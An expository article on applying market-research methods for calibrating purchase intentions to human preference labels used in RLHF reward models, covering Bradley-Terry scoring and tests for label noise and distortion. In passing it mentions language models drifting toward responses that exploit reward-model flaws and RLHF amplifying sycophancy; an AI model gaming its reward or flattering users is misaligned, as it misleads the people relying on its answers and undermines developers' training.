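# Correcting human preference labels for reward models with methods from purchase intention research

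## What preference labels and purchase intentions measure

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses. Developers train it on preference labels, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. They then use the scores to train the AI system or to choose among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It made the success of ChatGPT possible, and Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of several stages in training a language model today. RLHF matters most for qualities such as style and tone, where no program can check whether an answer is correct.

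Market researchers use purchase intentions, which are similar to preference labels. A purchase intention is a survey answer about how likely the respondent is to buy a product within a set time. Researchers can compare these answers with who actually buys, and use the comparison to correct later answers. Whether the same approach could correct preference labels is an open question that depends on how similar they are to purchase intentions.

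*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs with human preference labels. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) reports a purchase intention experiment in which the US Census Bureau questioned roughly 800 households in July 1964.

| | Preference label (Wang and colleagues) | Purchase intention (Juster) |
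|---|---|---|
| Material | A conversation with a chatbot and two possible replies from different AI models | A product, such as a car, and a period of 6, 12 or 24 months |
| Question | Which reply is better, and by how much? | What are the prospects that someone in the family will buy one in that period? |
| Possible answers | Six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or "Neither response is valid" | Eleven grades, from 0 (almost no chance, 1 in 100) to 10 (practically certain, 99 in 100) |
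| Who answers | Three to five annotators per pair | One member of the household |
| Next step | The researchers merge the answers into one label | Interviewers return in January 1965 and record purchases |

The annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. They could search the web but could not consult an AI system. Juster's eleven-point scale is still in use. Analysis Group's *How Purchase Probability Scales Can Shed Light on Consumer Purchase Intentions* discusses using it in lawsuits to measure the effect of advertising claims.

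### From a label to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a running example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that it is Cyril Ramaphosa and that the user should check a recent source, because political positions can change. If an annotator picks the second answer, the label records that choice but not the reason for it, which may have been the correct name, the fuller sentence or the warning.

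When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer has to merge their answers. Wang and colleagues average the three answers that agree most, but discard the pair if those three differ by more than two points. They also exclude pairs from training if the average is a tie. Some projects discard the grades at this stage. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that offered annotators eight grades of preference but trained the reward model only on which response they preferred.

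The next step turns choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that a response wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the response's score, gives:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

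The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference, usually written σ(r(A) − r(B)). It converts the difference into the probability that a person prefers A. The implied probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, 88% when A scores 2 points higher, and 95% when A scores 3 points higher. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101 and 100 imply the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

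To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They run both responses through it and compute a loss, a measure of error that training reduces:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point below. The gradient with respect to the scores is nearly three times as large in the second case.

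The size of the lead therefore depends on how often people agree. If three quarters of annotators prefer A, the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability is also 75%, which means a lead of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points. The lead does not depend on how much the annotators care, so a trivial improvement that nearly everyone notices can produce a bigger lead than a large improvement that divides people. Wang and colleagues scale the loss to give more weight to pairs with a stronger recorded preference.

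Developers can use the finished reward model to select outputs by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. They can also use it to train the language model itself, with an algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more likely. Liu and colleagues explain that this training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because otherwise the language model can drift towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model.

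The labels used to build a reward model can make a large difference to the language model trained with it. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, separately with two of their reward models. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model built on English labels, but only to 69.8 with the one built on multilingual labels. Both runs used the same starting model and algorithm, but the training prompts also differed.

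Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) shows that the method's loss comes from the same Bradley-Terry formula. Faulty labels can affect the language model with or without a separate reward model.

### Statements and behaviour

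Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, would choose or would pay, from revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices suggest they want. Rawat traces the idea of revealed preference to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. Hypothetical bias is the difference between answers given when nothing is at stake and choices with real consequences. For example, a respondent who tells an interviewer that buying a new car is "very probable" loses nothing if the family never buys one.

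A preference label is a stated preference, even though it looks like a choice. According to Rawat, RLHF learns a reward from human judgements and does not try to explain observed behaviour. This difference is easy to miss because economists also fit the Bradley-Terry model, which they call a binary logit model, to real purchases. The formula is the same whether or not the person choosing has to live with the result.

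Juster's experiment illustrates the other terms that a correction needs. The criterion behaviour is the later action or outcome that researchers want a statement to predict, here a purchase by January 1965. The households with both a July answer and a January record form a calibration sample. Calibration uses such a sample to convert statements into numbers that match observed rates of behaviour. For example, if three in ten of the households that marked "fair possibility (4 in 10)" had bought, the calibrated forecast for the next household with that answer would be 30%.

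Another quantity to consider for labels is preference intensity, which is how much better one response is than another.

### How far the analogy goes

Juster treated buying intentions as "probability statements in disguise". The standard surveys of the time asked people whether they planned or expected to buy, and interviewers sorted the replies into classes such as "definitely", "probably" and "no". A household in the "no" class could still have a real chance of buying, and these households accounted for most purchases because there were so many of them. Binary preference labels lose information in a similar way, since a narrow preference and an overwhelming one both become "A is better".

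Juster also thought that some respondents probably reported what they would like to do instead of what they were likely to do. Similarly, an annotator could pick the response that looks more thorough over the one they would find more useful. This is a conjecture from the analogy and needs to be tested separately on preference labels.

A purchase intention is a respondent's forecast of their own act. The researchers could check these forecasts because by January 1965 each household had either bought a car or not. But a preference label is a judgement of a text, and no later event shows whether it was true or false.

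Purchase intentions and preference labels also use different scales. An answer of "7 in 10" has a meaning by itself, and a household can be too optimistic about every product on the list, which would distort a sales forecast. A preference label only compares a response with the alternative shown. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct in any absolute sense, and that sometimes both responses are wrong. An annotator who overrates both by the same amount still gives the same label.

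The prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference came from people who were using chatbots, and more than 6,400 other people, recruited by the contractors Scale AI and Translated, labelled the responses. These annotators would never use the responses for anything, so there is no later behaviour to compare with their labels.

The annotators also followed instructions. Wang and colleagues told those judging computer code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established styles. An annotator who disliked comments was supposed to set that aside. Such labels therefore mix the annotator's taste with the developer's policy. When they differ from what users do, the developer may have intended the difference, and correcting the labels towards user behaviour would then remove something the developer wanted.

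Some researchers have asked users themselves which answers they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and chose the one they would prefer to receive. This is much closer to an intention question, although the choice is still a stated preference. The study also tested an existing reward model on 291 pairs for which the participants had a strong preference. At best, the model agreed with the participant 58.8% of the time, while always choosing the answer that made no use of personal information would have scored 55.0%. This suggests that a reward model can be poor at predicting what particular users say they want. However, all the pairs concerned whether the AI system should use its memory of the user, so the result may not hold for other kinds of request.

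Asking users can introduce its own error, because people may favour answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that, if this tendency is an important source of bias, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Lambert treats whether the same person should do both as an open research question.

### Overstatement, distortion and noise

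How much a correction can achieve depends on what is wrong with the labels. Noise is variation in people's answers that is unrelated to the responses, and collecting more labels averages it out. Distortion occurs when answers follow a feature that should not count, such as the order of the two responses. More labels then give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Overstatement occurs when an annotator exaggerates the strength of a preference, for example by marking "much better" when the difference would hardly matter to a user.

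These are hard to tell apart from the labels alone. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. The annotator may have a real but weak preference, in which case training on it can be reasonable. But the annotator may also have no underlying preference, or the choices may follow surface wording or presentation order. Whatever the cause, the Bradley-Terry model gives A the same lead of 1.1 points.

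Labels appear to be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. This rate was 74% when their first answer was "much better" and 59% when it was "slightly better". Wang and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. However, they attribute this partly to having removed outlying answers and contested pairs, so it is weak evidence about agreement in the raw labels.

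Some of the variation in preference labels is systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws on earlier research in which disagreement between annotators often followed patterns, and raises the possibility that one person's labels also shift as their state changes during labeling.

The recorded strength of a preference may partly reflect how a contractor runs the task. In the HelpSteer3-Preference data, the merged labels from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those from Translated's annotators cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between responses. The labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a record of how much the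 differences mattered to users might be.

Such a record would help only if the behaviour is better evidence of value than the label. Juster did not face this problem, because the survey was supposed to predict purchases themselves. A reward model is supposed to capture what people value, and a user's click or return visit is only indirect evidence of that. Rawat similarly argues that a reward score that fits people's preferences does not measure their welfare without further assumptions about how choices relate to well-being.

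## How well stated intentions predict purchases

Purchase intentions predict what people buy, but imperfectly. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reviews about 60 years of research and describes errors in both directions. Someone who intends to replace a car may lose their job and keep the old one, and someone who had no plan to buy a car may need one after an accident. The size and direction of the overall error vary with the product, the wording of the question and the period it covers.

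### Two surveys of the same households

In Juster's experiment, households first answered the Census Bureau's regular survey of buying intentions. A few days later, interviewers asked the same households to rate their chance of buying on the eleven-point scale. Juster then used interviews from January 1965 to see which answers had predicted purchases better.

The same households answered both surveys, so a difference between the results could not come from who answered. However, the probability questions always came second, after a detailed introduction and some practice on the scale, which may have given them an advantage.

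Juster found that stated probabilities explained 17.4% of the variance in car purchases (the differences between households in whether they bought a car), while stated intentions explained 9.3%. Together they explained 17.3%, after a small penalty for each extra variable, so the intentions added nothing to the probabilities.

Neither survey could have come close to 100%. Suppose that 100 households each have a 30% chance of buying. About 30 of them will buy, but even someone who knew those chances exactly could not tell which 30.

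| Answer to the intentions survey | Average stated probability of buying a car within six months | Share that bought one |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely, within six months | 66% | 42% |
| Probably, within six months | 48% | 57% |
| Maybe, within six months | 34% | 50% |
| Don't know about six months | 23% | 27% |
| No, for both six and twelve months | 6% | 11% |

Households that answered "definitely" bought less often than their stated probabilities implied, while those in every other class in the table bought more often than implied. The first three classes had at most 14 households each, so the order of their purchase rates is unreliable.

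The probability survey improved on the intentions survey mainly by separating households that had all answered "no" to the intentions survey. Of these 300 households, 180 gave a zero probability of buying a car in the next 6, 12 and 24 months, and 8 of them (4%) bought one. The other 120 gave a higher probability for at least one of those periods, and 24 of them (20%) bought one. Among households that did intend to buy, the probabilities were not clearly better than the stated intentions.

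To separate the purchases of households with and without a stated intention, Juster wrote the purchase rate of the whole population, x, as:

x = p·r + (1 − p)·s

Here p is the share of households that intend to buy, r is the share of those households that buy, and s is the share of all other households that buy. If 10% of households intend to buy and half of them do, they add 5 percentage points to the purchase rate. If 10% of the remaining households buy, they add 9 more. A forecaster who tracks only how many households intend to buy will miss any change in s. Juster reports that most of the variation in purchase rates over time came from households that did not intend to buy.

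In the experiment, households that answered "no" made 32 of the 67 car purchases, and those that answered "don't know" made another 10. Households with no stated intention to buy therefore made 63% of the purchases.

The results for household goods such as refrigerators and washing machines were similar but weaker. Probabilities again explained more than intentions, but intentions still added some predictive value. Juster was not sure why. One possibility is that a household with an 80% chance of buying one of four appliances answered "8 in 10" for each of them, when the correct answer for each was "2 in 10".

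Later research also supports asking for probabilities. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, concluded that probability questions yield more useful information than yes-or-no questions. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, cite two New Zealand studies in which Juster's scale predicted purchases substantially better than other intention scales.

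More answer options do not help if they are poorly labeled. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked 97 households about their buying plans using a "Plan-o-meter", a scale from 0 to 10 with words at only three points. Answers clustered at those points, and the full scale predicted purchases about as well as a simple split into high and low answers. Juster's pilot study in a Detroit suburb used words at every point but a number only in the middle ("50-50"), and answers clustered in the middle. When Juster added numbers to every point for the main experiment, that cluster disappeared.

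A scale for preference labels could have the same problem. If many annotators choose "better" instead of "slightly better" or "much better", the cause may be the wording of the grades and not the responses they compared.

### When people understate what they will do

Households in Juster's experiment understated their chance of buying a car, although hypothetical bias might be expected to make people exaggerate it. The average stated probability of buying one within six months was 12%, but 17% of households did, even though strikes in October and November 1964 had made new cars scarce. In the Detroit pilot, the average stated probability was 17% and the purchase rate was 22%.

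Part of the explanation is that errors at the ends of a scale can only go one way. Among households that mark 0, mistakes and unexpected events can only raise the purchase rate above the stated chance. Of the households that answered "no" to the intentions survey and then marked "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" for the next six months, 8% bought a car. At the other end, households that mark 10 can only buy less often than they predicted. Most households marked 0, so errors at the bottom of the scale had more effect on the average.

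Juster also found that households tended to buy sooner than they expected. The probability they gave for buying within twelve months explained 17.8% of the variance in purchases over the next six months, while the probability they gave for six months explained only 11.2%. Among households that gave the same six-month probability, those that gave a higher probability for a longer period were more likely to buy within six months. This pattern also appeared among households that had all marked 0 for six months, so errors at the ends of the scale cannot explain it.

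By contrast, Sun and Morwitz (2010) write in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* that respondents often exaggerate their future demand for new products, especially high-tech ones. Respondents also tend to overreport behaviour that others would approve of and underreport behaviour that others would not.

Developers therefore need to measure the direction of the error in preference labels. A developer who assumes that annotators exaggerate and shrinks every strong preference by the same proportion could make accurate labels worse.

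### How strong the link is

In a meta-analysis, Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988) found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, so intentions explained about 28% of the variance in behaviour. This average is not specific to purchases, because the meta-analysis covered research on the theory of reasoned action, a psychological theory about behaviour in general. The equivalent correlation for Juster's car probabilities is about 0.42.

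The correlation between stated intentions and purchases does not show whether people overstate their intentions. If every respondent doubled their stated probability of buying, the correlation would stay the same, but a sales forecast based on the answers would double. Similarly, preference labels could rank model responses correctly while exaggerating the gaps between them.

Sun and Morwitz give three reasons why intentions and purchases differ. The respondent may report an intention inaccurately, which is the only one of the three that is an error in the answer. The intention may change before the purchase, for example because the price falls. And a respondent who reports an intention accurately and keeps it may still fail to act on it, perhaps because the product is out of stock.

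The strength of the link also depends on the type of product and the length of time considered. Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) studied the factors that affect accuracy in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* In the 2007 version of the study, they reported that intentions correlated more strongly with purchases for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for nondurable ones, and over short periods than over long ones.

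These findings fit an older list of conditions that Armstrong and colleagues repeat. Intentions should predict well when:

- the event is important to the respondent
- the respondent has a plan
- the respondent is able to carry it out
- new information is unlikely to change it
- the person who answers is the person who decides
- the respondent answers correctly.

Buying a car within six months meets most of these conditions. People often buy a chocolate bar without planning to, so asking about their plans is a poor way to predict whether they will buy one.

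Preference labels from paid annotators, who never use the responses, fail several of the conditions, so 0.53 is not a reasonable estimate of how well their labels would correlate with what users do. Labels from users about their own requests meet more of the conditions.

### Comparing intentions with past sales

An intention survey is worth its cost only if it improves on the forecast a company could make without it. Companies usually have sales records, and the simplest forecast from them is that sales will continue as before. Armstrong and colleagues compared such forecasts with forecasts based on intentions, using three data sets on cars and one on wireless telephone services.

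Their benchmark assumed that sales would equal those of the previous period, plus half of any past trend. The car data had no significant trend, so the benchmark for cars assumed no change in sales. For the intention forecasts, they adjusted people's answers using the purchase rates of earlier respondents. They did this in four ways and also averaged the four resulting forecasts.

In the table below, an error of 1.00 equals the error from assuming no change, and lower figures are better.

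| Data | Period covered by the question | Number of forecasts | Error from past sales | Error from combined intention forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cars, 1978–87 | 14 months | 10 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| US cars, 1961–65 | 12 months | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| US cars, 1987–89 | 6 months | 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 2 months | 24 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 3 months | 12 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
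| US wireless, 1993–96 | 6 months | 8 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 12 months | 4 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The combined intention forecasts had errors about a third lower on average than forecasts from past sales. Each of the four methods also beat past sales in every row, although sometimes only narrowly. In the French data, one method's error was 0.97 times that of the past-sales forecast. The absolute gains could be small too. About 20% of the French sample bought a car each year, and the forecast from past sales missed the true figure by only 0.66 percentage points on average. There were also only 65 forecasts, and 48 of them concerned a single type of service.

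The only earlier study of the question, by Lee, Elango and Schnaars in 1997, found instead that past sales of cars and houses predicted future sales better than buying intentions did. Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by applying each study's approach to the other's data, as far as the data allowed. With either approach, intentions were the better predictor in Armstrong and colleagues' data, and past sales were the better predictor in the 1997 data.

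The conflict therefore seems to come from the data. The earlier study used a survey by the Conference Board, a US business research group, whose only answer options were "yes", "no" and "maybe". The survey covered about 3,000 households a month, a small sample for purchases as rare as a house. The sales figures came from industry and government publications, so the researchers could not tell how often respondents who gave each answer went on to buy. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most likely cause was the question or the sampling, but they could not be certain.

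A comparison with a simple alternative is just as useful for preference labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested an existing reward model that did better than chance but only barely better than always choosing the answer without personal information.

### How asking changes behaviour

Armstrong and colleagues also considered another explanation for their results. They counted purchases by the same people who had answered the survey. If answering a question about buying makes people more likely to do what they said, intentions will look more accurate than they are.

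There is good evidence that asking people about their purchase intentions affects whether they buy. Sun and Morwitz cite two studies in which consumers who took part in an intentions survey were more likely to buy than similar consumers who did not. One of the studies found a smaller effect among people with more experience of the product. Sun and Morwitz add that few studies include an unsurveyed group, so most researchers cannot measure the effect in their own data.

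Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) estimated how much asking strengthens the link between intentions and purchases. An article on their study at MarketingProfs explains the problem they faced: to compare surveyed people with others, they needed to know the intentions of people they had never asked. They solved it in four steps:

1. They recorded the purchases of two similar groups of consumers, only one of which answered a question about purchase intentions.
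2. Within the surveyed group, they fitted a regression, a formula that predicted each person's stated intention from demographic information and past behaviour.
3. They used the formula to predict an intention for every person in both groups.
4. They calculated the correlation between predicted intentions and actual purchases in each group.

The third step used predictions even for the surveyed people, whose real answers were known. This kept the comparison fair, because real answers in one group and predictions in the other would have differed in accuracy. The method works only if the two groups are alike, which random assignment makes likely. It captures only the part of an intention that demographics and past behaviour can predict.

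The researchers applied the method to customers of a French online grocer and to large US samples of car and computer buyers. On average, the correlation was 58% higher in the surveyed groups. For example, a correlation of 0.20 among unsurveyed people would correspond to about 0.32 among surveyed people. At the grocer, a one-point difference in predicted intention, on a five-point scale, was associated with an extra €52.71 of profit per surveyed customer and €23.95 per unsurveyed customer.

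The survey increased purchases among consumers with positive intentions and reduced them among consumers with negative intentions, so it did not simply make people like the product more. The researchers concluded that the question reminded people of their existing intentions. Without the reminder, people were more open to other influences, such as mood or a sales promotion.

This can mislead a researcher who fits a calibration only on surveyed people, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that, without a survey, 40% of people with positive intentions buy a product and 20% of people with negative intentions do. A survey changes these rates to 50% and 10%. The researcher, who sees only surveyed people, uses 50% and 10% to forecast sales of another product, for which 80% of the population has positive intentions:

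- Forecast: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%
- Actual rate among people nobody surveyed: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

If the population were evenly divided between positive and negative intentions, the overall forecast would match the actual rate of 30%, but the forecasts would still be 10 points too high for people with positive intentions and 10 points too low for the rest.

This may help to explain another result from Armstrong and colleagues. They checked their wireless forecasts against subscription figures from a different sample of households and from a firm that tracked the whole market. Intentions still predicted better than past sales, so the effect of asking people about their intentions could not explain the whole advantage. But the forecasts were of total sales, where opposite errors can partly cancel out. A reward model has to score individual responses, so those errors could still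 matter.

The same problem could affect preference labels if a developer asked users to compare responses and then calibrated the labels against what those users did next. Choosing a response might make a user more likely to act on it, so the labels would seem to predict behavior better than they do for the many users who never give a label. This is an inference from consumer research, but the developer could test it by not asking a random group of users for labels and applying the same four steps to both groups.

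## Testing preference labels for instability and distortion

Developers usually have no later behaviour to compare with preference labels, but they can compare the labels with each other. A label that reflects what someone values should stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the day or the order of the responses.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, draw on survey research to sort annotators' answers into four kinds. (The paper's running title is *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.)

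- A **genuine preference** reflects the annotator's values or tastes. Developers can train on it.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the annotator assembles on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. Developers should improve the question and treat the answer with caution.
- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies because the task requires it. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
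- A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure of the task, for example when the annotator misunderstands it. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he found that many people's answers on many policy issues were almost unrelated to the answers they gave at other times.

To tell these kinds apart, a data team would sensibly start by repeating items, because the results give a baseline for the other tests.

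### Repeating items

In a repeat test, annotators judge some pairs again without seeing their first answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people do not answer from memory. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That many repeats can separate a very consistent annotator from one who answers at random, but can't support much finer distinctions. Someone whose true rate of agreement is 70% could easily score between 50% and 90% on 20 repeats.

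The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people favoured the same response 68% of the time, shows how to interpret a result. Suppose that people have a favourite in every pair and choose it with the same probability, q, on each occasion. Their two answers match if they choose the favourite both times or neither time:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 68% gives q = 0.8, so about one label in five would go against the person's own favourite. For pairs that people first marked "slightly better", about three in ten would. These estimates are rough because the study also allowed ties. The researchers tested reward models only on strong preferences because people's labels were inconsistent.

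Repeats cannot reveal a stable distortion. An annotator who always picks the longer response will give the same answer every time.

Few public datasets include planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM. In this dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated AI responses on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had rated responses to two very similar prompts. In 136 of them (19.91%), the scores were at least 15 points apart.

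This percentage does not measure instability alone, because the responses often differed too. Only 65 of the 136 cases had identical responses, and in 44 of those the same model had produced both. In a larger pool of PRISM pairs, gaps of at least 15 points appeared in 54% of pairs with loosely similar prompts and 55% of pairs with identical prompts. If the gaps came mainly from people changing their minds about the same content, they should become rarer as the prompts become more alike. Differences between the responses are a more likely cause.

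The 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model are better evidence of instability. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These shares cover only cases with conflicting scores, so they do not measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes.

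### Rewording items

A rewording test uses two wordings of the same question. For example, a team could ask some annotators "Is this response helpful?" and others "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would not be a fair test, because it adds a second criterion.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for wording effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words.

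| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Share of people whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large individual differences were about as common for the app prompt as for the reactor prompt. For the app, these differences nearly cancelled out in the average, as noise would. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so the second wording made people more lenient overall.

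This test has some weaknesses. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might see a real difference between two requests about a reactor. PluriHarms also has no identical repeats, so some of the individual differences might have appeared without any change in wording. In this dataset, people rated the harmfulness of prompts, which is a different task from choosing between responses.

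### Swapping the order of responses

To test for order effects, a team shows an annotator the same two responses in both orders. An annotator who picks the response on the left both times is choosing by position.

Many projects only randomise the order of the responses, which is cheaper. This keeps position from favouring either response overall, but some labels still depend on it. Those labels split about evenly between the two responses and move the measured preference rate towards 50%.

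In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), AI models chose between human-written and AI-written texts. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written, position decided its choice for 72% of the items. It preferred the AI-written text 83% of the time among the remaining items, but only 63% of the time across all its choices. Randomising the order therefore turns position bias from a distortion into noise, and a reward model trained on such labels would underestimate the preferred response's lead.

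Pooling many labels can still give a reproducible result. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of human preferences about advertising in AI responses, randomised the order and then repeatedly split the preference labels into random halves. The halves agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the responses carried an advertising label and 0.966 when they did not. However, a habit that most annotators share would appear in both halves, so high reliability does not rule out distortion.

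### Secretly swapping the choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone else changes their answer. The experiment follows research on "choice blindness", in which psychologists secretly swapped people's choices between faces and the participants noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For half of the comparisons, a new page then showed one response and asked the participant to explain why they had chosen it. Four of each person's ten pages showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out the error in only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

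Wu concludes that annotators do not detect swapped preferences. But the explanations they wrote are also consistent with another reading, which is that some people noticed and did not object:

| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
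| Gave a vague reason that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants clearly adopted the swapped response in only about a fifth of cases. Nine people who had not objected to any swap later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. Others may have written from memory without reading the page closely.

Wu argues that developers need not care whether an annotator missed an error or noticed it and said nothing, because the faulty label remains either way. This would be true if a software bug had reversed the label. In an ordinary project, though, nobody swaps the responses and the annotator's first choice stands. Nobody in the experiment judged the same pair twice, so it does not show that those first choices were unstable.

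Wu's results suggest that written explanations, such as those in HelpSteer3-Preference, are a weak check on label quality. Participants wrote justifications for choices they had not made, and these were similar in length and timing to those for their real choices.

### Comparing stated priorities with ratings

People can give consistent ratings and still reward something other than what they say they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests this using PRISM. Before talking to any AI model, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, range of viewpoints and fit with their own values. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

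The researchers compared responses that the same person had rated for the same prompt, so neither an easy question nor a generous rater could explain the results. Features the survey did not ask about were at least as closely related to ratings as simple text measures of the seven qualities, and length had the strongest association.

The researchers then tested whether people who gave a quality a higher priority also rewarded it more. They measured each quality in three ways. The last column below shows how many more rating points, on average, a quality earned when a person's priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

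| Measure of the quality | Example for factuality | Extra rating points |
|---|---|---|
| A simple text measure | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| A combination of twelve text features | The combination that best predicted how factual participants found a response | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions | How factual other participants found the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

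The gap between priorities and ratings shrinks because people seem to state their priorities in terms of the qualities they perceive. Someone who wants factual answers does not count capitalised words, and the number of them in a response was almost unrelated to how factual participants found it. A researcher who used that count to measure factuality could wrongly conclude that people ignore their own priorities.

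The improvement could have other causes. Other people's perceptions are averages over many ratings, so they contain less noise than features of a single response. Participants also tended to see the same models as good at everything, so the result might reflect overall quality. To check this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity. Using perceptions alone, the correct pairs gave an average of 0.93 extra points and the wrong pairs −0.06, so overall quality cannot explain the whole result.

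Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. The relative importance they gave to the seven qualities did not predict this difference. A team that wants to know how long responses should be would do better to ask about length than about helpfulness.

This test works better for groups than for individuals. The median participant had only six conversations. Estimates of how much weight each person gave to a feature, made separately from two halves of their conversations, had an average correlation of just 0.02. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's ratings together improved them by 1.11 points.

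In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. A model trained to adapt to each person's earlier ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings.

A mismatch between a person's stated priorities and their ratings also does not show which is wrong. The person may say they value safety because it sounds responsible, or may rate an attractive answer highly even though they would regret following it.

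### Comparing groups of annotators

Consistency tests can't detect some problems. One annotator may think "helpful" means informative, while another thinks it means emotionally supportive. If each applies their own definition consistently, their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

A team can find such cases by comparing annotators from different groups who usually give similar ratings and looking for items on which they diverge. Psychologists call this divergence differential item functioning. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Without interviews, the team can't rule out that the groups actually value different things.

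Ghafouri and colleagues also compared more and less consistent annotators in PluriHarms. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They counted annotators with lower ratios as more consistent. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

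These changes are not necessarily corrections. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also changed it for 11.

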